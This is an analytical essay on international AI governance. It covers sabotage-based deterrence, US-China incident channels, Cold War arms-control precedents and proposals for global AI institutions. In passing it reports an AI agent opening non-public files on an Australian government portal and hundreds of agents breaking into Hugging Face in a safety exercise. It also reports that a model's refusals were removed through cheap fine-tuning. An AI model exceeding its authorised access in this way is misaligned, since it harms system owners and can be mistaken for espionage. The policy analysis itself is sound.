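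*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a standoff already exists in which states can sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, since large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A rival could begin with spying and secret sabotage, move on to open cyber attacks, and in the worst case bomb a data centre. The paper argues that if every government knew this, none would gamble on an attempt at dominance. It also proposes keeping AI chips from terrorists and small rogue states, and competing in ordinary uses of AI.

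The main attraction of threatening sabotage is that it does not depend on trust. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a voluntary halt unrealistic because armies want the abilities that would trigger it. They also think that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would alarm China into attacking the programme. Their proposal accepts that fear and tries to use it to promote stability.

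But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everybody would notice. Under MAIM, a government has to act against research before it succeeds, based on intelligence about what it might produce. Two earlier attempts to stop a weapons programme show how difficult that can be.

### Iraq's reactor and Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The attack succeeded in the narrow sense that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

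In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to examine how Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor affected Iraq's nuclear ambitions. She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a fully organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with more money and staff, and it turned to enriching uranium, which was easier to hide from inspectors. By 1991 the programme had brought Iraq much closer to a bomb, but defeat in the Gulf War stopped it.

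Defenders of the attack reply that Saddam might have sought a bomb anyway, and that a working reactor would have given him a second way to build one. Nobody can rule this out, but the raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and Iraq then ran a weapons programme that they failed to find. The 2025 strikes on Iran similarly ended inspections of the bombed sites.

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges.

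Iran replaced the machines within months, and the plant's total output of enriched uranium kept rising. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the operation took exceptional resources and slowed enrichment only temporarily. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), argued that it may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed. Others think the delay was valuable because it gave sanctions and diplomacy more time and made an Israeli air strike less urgent.

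Stuxnet killed nobody and did not start a war, which supports the idea that sabotage can stay limited. But it spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran. It also could not deter anyone while it was secret, because Iran's engineers did not know they were under attack.

### Would the threat deter an AI project?

To sabotage a dangerous project, a government must detect it in time. Osirak was a large building with a known purpose and a predictable starting date. A huge data centre is also visible, but spies would have the same trouble as treaty inspectors in telling training from ordinary use, and better algorithms would make training harder to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to supply the missing information, and describe most AI companies as easy to penetrate. Companies that improved their security against theft would also make this kind of deterrence less reliable.

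States may have very little time to respond to a rival's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, which they suggest might compress ten years of progress into one. At that rate, a country with a seven-month lead could double it in three weeks, before its rival's leaders had agreed on what their intelligence showed.

Both sides also need to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but AI progresses gradually, and nobody has agreed on when developing a model counts as a bid for dominance. A government may wait too long because it fears making a mistake, or attack a company that is only improving a chatbot because it fears falling behind.

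Limiting escalation can make such mistakes more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts the harm from a rival's dominance at 100 and the expected harm from retaliation at 20, and that sabotage always works. It would gain on average by attacking any project it thought more than 20% likely to be a bid for dominance. Most projects just above that threshold would be innocent. If hotlines and remote data centres reduced the expected harm from retaliation to 5, the threshold would fall to 5%. The threat of sabotage would be more believable, but the government would also have less reason to be sure before attacking.

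*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Israel could bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor without much fear of retaliation partly because Iraq was already at war with Iran, but an attack on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

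Hendrycks and colleagues recognise several of these problems. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders in advance, agree not to fortify data centres, and let rivals inspect them so that ordinary AI services do not become targets. They also suggest AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying. These measures would make the threat safer, but most need the rival's cooperation. Even a threat that worked perfectly would deter only attempts at superintelligence, and would not stop a government from using existing models to spy on its citizens or break into a hospital's network.

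## What can the United States and China agree on while they compete?

The United States and China can most easily agree to warn each other about AI accidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, because neither promise would set them back in their technological race. They have accepted both in principle. But as of late November 2026 they had not publicly explained how the warnings would work, and they had given different accounts of what their presidents had agreed about military AI. A negotiated slowdown is much less likely, since the United States wants to keep its lead and China wants to catch up.

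### How the Cold War rivals did it

The United States and the Soviet Union reached useful agreements before they agreed to limit any weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the leaders' messages to each other took hours to arrive, so Nikita Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Moscow radio. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a hotline. It carried written messages, because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

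A less famous agreement, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, is a closer model for AI. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. Governments normally prefer to hide such mistakes, but hiding this one would have been more dangerous than admitting it if the other side mistook the explosion for an attack.

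By 1972, American and Soviet warships were regularly following each other at close range, and some had collided. That year's Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and to stop aiming weapons at passing ships. The two navies also met every year to review complaints, usually without publicity. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both navies wanted the agreement to work because either could lose a ship. The agreement did not settle legal disputes, however. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in part of the Black Sea where the Soviet Union said they had no right to sail.

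| Agreement | What each side had to do | What it delivered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Staff the line and keep it working | Quick, private messages in a crisis | Whether leaders would tell the truth |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Stop harassing the other's ships and aircraft | Fewer dangerous encounters | The size of each navy |
| First strategic arms limits (SALT I), 1972 | Freeze the number of missile launchers | A ceiling that satellites could check | The number of warheads |
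| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destroy ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and admit inspectors | 2,692 missiles destroyed by 1991 | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and all of China's |

SALT I barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding launchers from them. A joint commission handled complaints in private. But the agreement froze launchers without limiting warheads, so the two countries kept competing by putting several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads rose for years. Better algorithms could undermine a limit on AI chips in the same way.

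The INF Treaty went further than SALT I because Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. American inspectors were permanently stationed outside a missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

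The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but SALT I came nine years after the hotline and the INF Treaty 24 years after it. If AI talks took as long as those treaties, governments would be negotiating limits on systems that companies had long since replaced.

### Nuclear arms after New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no binding agreement followed. The treaty expired in February 2026. Each country can now lawfully put more warheads on the missiles it already has, and neither can send inspectors to count them.

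President Trump has called for a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. If all three cut their arsenals by a fifth, the United States and Russia would keep their lead, with about 4,000 warheads each to China's 480. A common ceiling of 1,000 would end that lead, because the United States and Russia would have to scrap four-fifths of their warheads while China could add 400. These opposite results help explain why the three have not agreed on either formula. China also has a reason to wait, since the Pentagon projects that it will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek (2026) in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge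 nuclear risk talks*.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated Ronald Reagan's 1984 line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. Still, this was the first time all three leaders had met to discuss nuclear risks. The Cold War agreements also began with small steps, although the hotline, unlike this declaration, came with equipment and staff.

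### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but neither explained how anyone could check compliance when their launch systems are secret.

Talks under President Trump began with a different subject. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed a protocol at the Beijing summit of May 2026 to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining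 the advantage (Asia Times, 2026). If each government believes that the other is negotiating from weakness, it has a reason to hold out for better terms.

On 20 September Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This made an agreement easier to reach, although the two sides argue most about chips. Five days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

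Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly before the meeting with Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) Chinese accounts of the meeting contain a much more general remark by Xi.

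| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Next exchange after September | By November | In November |
| Three-way nuclear arms control, September | Trump argued for it | Not among the eight published points |
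| Military AI, November | Humans always involved in military decisions, and no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI should always remain under human control |

The September entries come from the White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reproduces in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's reply about the name is in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Xi's words in November are in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

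The two accounts of November are compatible, since AI that is always under human control would presumably be under human control in war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding about military decisions. The governments' accounts also differed after the May summit. The White House said that both presidents wanted to denuclearise North Korea, but Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* found that Chinese statements did not confirm this. Bessent's version is therefore better evidence of what the United States thinks it heard than of what China promised.

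His wording also contains two different rules. One requires humans to be involved in "any" military decision, which a ship's gun that shoots down missiles in automatic mode might violate. The other bans only "major" actions, so it might allow a drone to pick its own target. The United States probably did not mean the stricter rule, because in September its defense secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In late November TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Public accounts also leave unclear whether officials held the separate exchange on AI that both governments had promised for November.

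### An incident on a government portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI opened non-public files on a government portal in Australia, an American ally. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff might have found an American program in their files in that time and taken it for espionage.

To prevent that, the US government would first have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. American rules would not clearly cover this one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but it defines such incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic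 risks. An incident in which an agent only opened some files would probably not qualify, and the reports go to California, not to the federal officials who would run the channel. Chinese rules give operators of critical networks as little as an hour to report a serious attack on their own systems, but that is a different duty from reporting what their own AI has done to somebody else.

A reporting deadline would also shorten only part of the delay, because it would normally start when the company discovered the incident. If a company took 60 days to notice what its agent had done and then had three days to report it, China would still wait nine weeks for the warning. The duty would therefore have to require companies to keep records of what their agents do and check them promptly.

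The governments also need a threshold for reporting incidents, and the experts VOA interviewed would set it at different levels. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country could trigger an alert, which would cover the portal case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, nobody would have to report the portal case. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor alerts, while a high one would leave out the intrusions that a suspicious government is most likely to misread.

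A research institute linked to the Chinese state has proposed avoiding this choice through shared terms for AI risks and agreed levels of response. The scale below is an invented example of how such levels might work.

| Level | Example | Deadline for the alert | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent opens private files but changes nothing | 72 hours | Technical staff |
| 2 | An agent disables a service, or its developer cannot stop it | 6 hours | Technical staff and senior officials |
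| 3 | An agent enters a nuclear command system or something similarly critical | Immediately | The national leaders |

The portal would be at level 1. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication about an incident like the one at level 3 should quickly reach both leaders.

The alert must also reach somebody who can act on it. At 3 p.m. in Washington in June, it is 3 a.m. in Beijing. The United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem in 1987 by agreeing to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which had staff on duty day and night. The AI channel would need technical staff too, because the first message should include the network addresses the agent used and the traces it left, so that the ministry could find the agent in its own records. But as of 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes'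 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a good connection is not enough if the other government chooses not to answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, describing the flaw in the alert would help the ministry repair its portal, but it would also give Chinese hackers a way into other systems. The American officials might send the addresses at once and describe the flaw only after the software's maker had fixed it.

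The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the alert, since a spy could claim that an intrusion was an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the intrusions by American AI agents are accidents and the rest are espionage, and that spies send a false alert a quarter of the time. If every accident produces an alert, an alert raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 20% to 50%, and silence means that it was espionage. But if half of the accidents go unreported for months, an alert raises the chance to only 33%. Silence during those months lowers it from 20% to 14%, so an innocent company that is slow to report looks guiltier than it would have without a channel. Slow reporting like Australia's could therefore make the channel harmful in some cases.

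Open-weight models leave another gap. If somebody in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, there may be no Chinese company that knows about the attack and can send the warning.

### Warnings, common rules or a slowdown

Some experts would limit cooperation to warnings and conversation for now. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal in the short term is to discuss how each country sees the risks. These steps are attractive because neither government has to reveal its best models or trust the other very far, but an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

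The Chinese institute proposes somewhat more, a common set of levels for classifying incidents. Its best argument is that people who use different words will lose time in an emergency, and these two governments have not even agreed on what to call the technology. An official who receives an alert about "loss of control" needs to know whether the company has lost track of one agent or can't shut down a thousand. The main objection is that a government could report whichever level suits it, such as level 1 for an embarrassing level 2 incident. But governments would play down incidents without common levels too, and with them the other side could at least point to the agreed definition.

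China wants global rules and a central role for the United Nations. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. The two remarks are compatible if Trump will accept rules that he and Xi negotiate but not rules from an international body. That position would leave room for a bilateral channel and perhaps common testing methods.

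A negotiated slowdown would be the most demanding agreement. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. *Pacing the Frontier* also argues for a negotiated slowdown. The argument resembles the stag hunt. A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, but if all the leaders slow down together, they keep their positions and gain time to make their systems safe. Some American politicians want to go further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

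The Trump administration rejects the comparison because it thinks there is a prize for coming first. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said after returning from Shenzhen. Bessent also says that AI attacks come from Chinese models, and that America's best protection is for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. Bessent's first claim is too sweeping, since VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. His second is a stronger argument against a slowdown by Americans alone than against one that Chinese companies join. If Chinese companies slowed down too, the attackers' future models would also improve more slowly, and defenders would have longer to repair their software.

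A slowdown is difficult for China because a freeze in late 2026 would preserve an American advantage, much as an equal percentage cut in warheads would. Wang Yi has said that the "fairness" he wants in relations with Washington includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). American chip controls, which Washington tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting, make it harder to present a freeze as anything other than a way to preserve the American advantage. The United States could offer chips in return for a slowdown, but it would then lose some of the lead that the freeze was supposed to protect.

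A slowdown would also need far better verification than an incident channel would, because a country that secretly kept training might take the lead. For these reasons, agreement on one looks out of reach for the present governments. A serious accident could change that, as the Cuban missile crisis changed attitudes to the hotline, and the governments could settle the details more easily if researchers had already worked on them.

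### Which shared interests survive the rivalry?

The strongest interest the United States and China share is avoiding an accidental war. That interest grows as relations get worse, because a government that already expects an attack is more likely to mistake a malfunction for one. Warning a rival about an accident also protects the country that sends the warning, so the incident channel has the best prospects if the two governments staff it and write down the thresholds for using it.

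Human control over nuclear weapons should also survive, since no president is likely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without him. Neither government can verify the other's promise, but each has reason to keep its own whatever the other does. The broader understanding about military decisions is more fragile. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. If one side came to believe that waiting for human approval would lose a battle, it would be under pressure to remove the human or leave him too little time to disagree.

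Both governments also want to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent has named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as a possible topic. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on a similar problem when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But keeping these abilities scarce would mean restricting the most capable open-weight models, and Chinese companies compete for foreign users partly by giving them away. China might accept a narrower rule, such as requiring developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before they release it.

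The United States and China can more easily compare safety methods. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union learn the general idea behind the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Similarly, China's use of methods for stopping a runaway AI agent makes the United States safer. Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share, because a detailed list of the information a model needs to help build a weapon is partly a set of instructions for building one.

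Cooperation even on these shared interests needs to be protected from other disputes. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue began within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*), and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The yearly meetings of the American and Soviet navies depended much less on who was in charge, because the officers had a written agreement and a routine of their own.

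## What could international institutions do about AI?

As of the end of 2026, international bodies can assess AI, compare ways of testing it and offer training, but none can enter a company's data centre or punish a government for breaking a rule. Older institutions in other fields do each of these jobs. The IAEA is the best known and the hardest to copy, because its inspectors check governments' treaty commitments, and no treaty limits the development of frontier AI.

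| Function | Older model | Why it worked | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Climate panel (IPCC) | Scientists judge the evidence and governments approve the summaries | A UN panel that reports every year |
| Common standards | Civil aviation body (ICAO) | Countries can refuse flights from states that fall short | Joint tests by national institutes, and voluntary standards |
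| Inspection | IAEA | A treaty defines what inspectors look for | Nothing comparable |
| Incident response | Nuclear accident warnings and air crash investigations | Other countries usually find out anyway | A US–China channel without published procedures |
| Sharing of benefits | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Members share machines that few could afford alone | Offers of training and access |

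### A climate panel for AI

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, governments help choose the questions and approve each report's summary, while scientists assess the evidence. A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. But this process is far too slow for AI. Each round of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

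The UN General Assembly chose a faster design in 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which must report every year. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's abilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may get it too late to act.

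Developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel and have more say in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and largely got their way. This lets the panel work quickly, but a government can more easily ignore a finding it never approved. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel would set its own rules. Because four members work mainly for large American technology companies, Tony Oweke questioned in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations whether the panel can stay independent of the industry. Oweke had represented developing countries in the negotiations, so he is not neutral. His concern is reasonable, though a panel without anyone from industry would know less about frontier models.

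The panel's findings feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which cannot make binding decisions. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states taking part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was the one theme that could unite participants. The United States and China attended, but *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) describes both as reluctant to make collective commitments. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

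### Summits and common standards

A separate series of summits began with the dangers of frontier AI and gradually turned towards access and economic growth.

| Summit | Main result |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
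| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration built on voluntary cooperation |

Komaitis quotes Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative as saying that the summits and the Dialogue have produced "few sustained mechanisms for collective action". The main exceptions are an international scientific report, which Bengio also leads, and a network of national AI safety and security institutes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched the network in November 2024, but China is not a member.

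The institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results. A model may pass or fail depending on how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use or which language the tester writes in, so two governments that disagree about a model's dangers need to know whether they measured the same thing. But the network has no right to demand a model from its developer.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), founded under a 1944 treaty, has a better way to get its standards followed. Its members can close their airports to unsafe carriers, though ICAO itself cannot ground an aircraft. In 2015 it publicly flagged serious failings in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and Thailand overhauled its regulator. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

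Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose regulation met a common standard, and members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or sell them chips. This threat would work fairly well against a company that sells a service abroad, but it would do little to stop the spread of an open-weight model, which people in other countries can download. Aviation regulators also have decades of crash data, whereas the UN panel found AI evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

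The Council of Europe's AI convention is the clearest attempt at binding common rules. It sets general duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and members must report to each other on what they have done. It has a broad exemption for national security and contains no technical tests for frontier models.

### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA was a frequent model, but most of the studies that discussed it also stressed that it fits AI badly.

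International inspections could cover frontier AI despite the common objection that private companies develop most of it. The IAEA already inspects reactors owned by private Japanese power companies, because Japan accepted inspections and requires the companies to admit the inspectors. A government could do the same for AI developers if it passed the necessary law, but persuading it to do so would be difficult when a company's models may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

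AI also has no single material that inspectors can control. Chips come closest, but releasing a trained model has no nuclear parallel. Some of the works that Hatz reviewed reach more hopeful conclusions. Baker (2023) argues that verifying compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it is for a nuclear one if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early.

AI's many civilian uses would also make it hard to inspect. Nuclear inspectors visit power stations, fuel plants and laboratories, but inspectors responsible for all AI would have to visit banks, hospitals and shops. An agency could avoid most of these visits by inspecting only the largest training sites, though it would then miss most everyday abuse.

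The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. The IAEA opened about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and inspections covering all of a country's nuclear material came only in the 1970s. If the computing power used to train notable AI models keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it will increase about 65-fold in three and a half years. An AI agency would therefore need authority to revise its technical rules without a new treaty each time.

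The review gives less attention to which countries would be inspected, which may matter more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons and exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency would have to do the reverse and inspect the leading powers. According to the UN panel's figures in The Indian Express, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Inspections limited to the other countries, which would include the states most willing to join an agency, would cover only a tenth of that total.

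An agency would also need a rule to enforce. Until governments agree on what AI developers may not do, inspectors could count chips and test models but could not say that anyone had cheated. A modest agency might still be useful because it could train inspectors, agree on methods and collect declarations before a crisis created demand for a treaty.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it provides concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning that rivals will reject a system that seems to preserve one country's lead. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to copy its institutions. Many of the reviewed authors prefer to combine parts of several institutions.

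### Warnings and investigations

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires states to warn other countries of a nuclear accident that may affect them. The duty is credible partly because radiation detectors abroad would expose a state that stayed silent. AI incidents leave no similar trace for other countries to detect. Australia, for example, did not learn about the OpenAI agent on its portal for 84 days.

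Air crash investigations are a useful model for what should follow a warning. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built it may take part. Investigators try to prevent another crash, not to assign blame, which makes airlines and manufacturers more willing to cooperate. In the portal case, similar rules would let Australian officials lead the inquiry and examine the agent's records with American experts, a right that no international agreement gives them today.

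The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a common format for reporting AI incidents, but using it is voluntary for governments and companies. Hatz cites Ortega's (2025) recommendation that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Otherwise, a company has to decide after an embarrassing incident has already happened.

### Access in return for restraint

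Countries without frontier models have a fairness complaint similar to the one about the nuclear treaty. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of them offer the chips used for AI. Many governments therefore depend on systems they can't build or audit. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

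Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that restricting open-weight models would worsen this dependence and could also make AI less safe, because people who lost lawful access would turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and unmonitored foreign providers. Gomes proposes wide access combined with monitoring devices on chips and an international body with some of the IAEA's functions.

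The security objection is that a user can remove a model's refusals very cheaply. Gomes acknowledges this and cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) did so with ten training examples for less than $0.20. They used a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, so the problem is not limited to open weights. But a company can close a customer's account or stop offering fine-tuning, whereas it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Monitoring devices on new chips would not help much if the downloaded model could also run on an old computer.

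The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Most governments cannot build a frontier AI model anyway, so their promise not to build one has little value to the United States or China. They could offer other kinds of help in exchange. Malaysia could refuse to host unregistered training runs, for example, and any country could help trace smuggled chips.

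| What a country could receive | What it could promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap use of a frontier model on the developer's servers | To identify users and investigate abuse | The developer or its government could cut off access |
| Time on chips in an inspected data centre | To register large training runs | Users could disguise their work |
| Smaller open-weight models, tested before release | To regulate companies that modify them | Nobody can recall the models |
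| Training and equipment for its own AI testers | To share results and incident reports | Some tests could reveal dangerous methods |

The first exchange is the safest for the supplier but the least attractive to a country that wants independence. The last may be the easiest to start, because it gives a government some ability to judge the systems it buys while spreading few dangerous capabilities.

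Two proposals in Hatz's review build such exchanges into a larger agreement. "Chips for Peace" would have members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict chip sales to non-members. "NPT+" would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of the benefits. Both would give outsiders a reason to join, but they could also divide the world by limiting chips to members.

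States could do AI research together in a joint laboratory. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, so its members have little reason to fear each other's access. A joint laboratory for frontier AI could not safely publish everything, and its members might compete to use what it built. A joint laboratory would be much better suited to research on AI safety or on AI for minority languages.

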